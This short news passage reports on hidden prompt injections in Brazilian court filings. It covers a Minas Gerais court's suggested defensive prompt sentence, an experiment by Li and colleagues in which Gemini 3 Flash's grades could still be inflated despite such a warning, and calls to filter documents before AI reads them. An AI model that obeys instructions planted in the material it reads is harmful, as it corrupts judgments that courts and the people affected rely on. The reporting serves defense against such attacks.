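The state court of Minas Gerais has suggested a sentence that staff can add to their prompts to tell the AI not to obey instructions in the parties' filings. Adding it is easy, but in Li and colleagues' grading experiment, more than half of Gemini 3 Flash's marks could still be inflated despite a similar warning. Dierle Nunes, the law professor who warned about hidden commands in 2025, wants courts to filter and check documents before any AI reads them. The council told the BBC that work had begun on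 a new rule about prompt injection, a national survey and an awareness campaign for lawyers.
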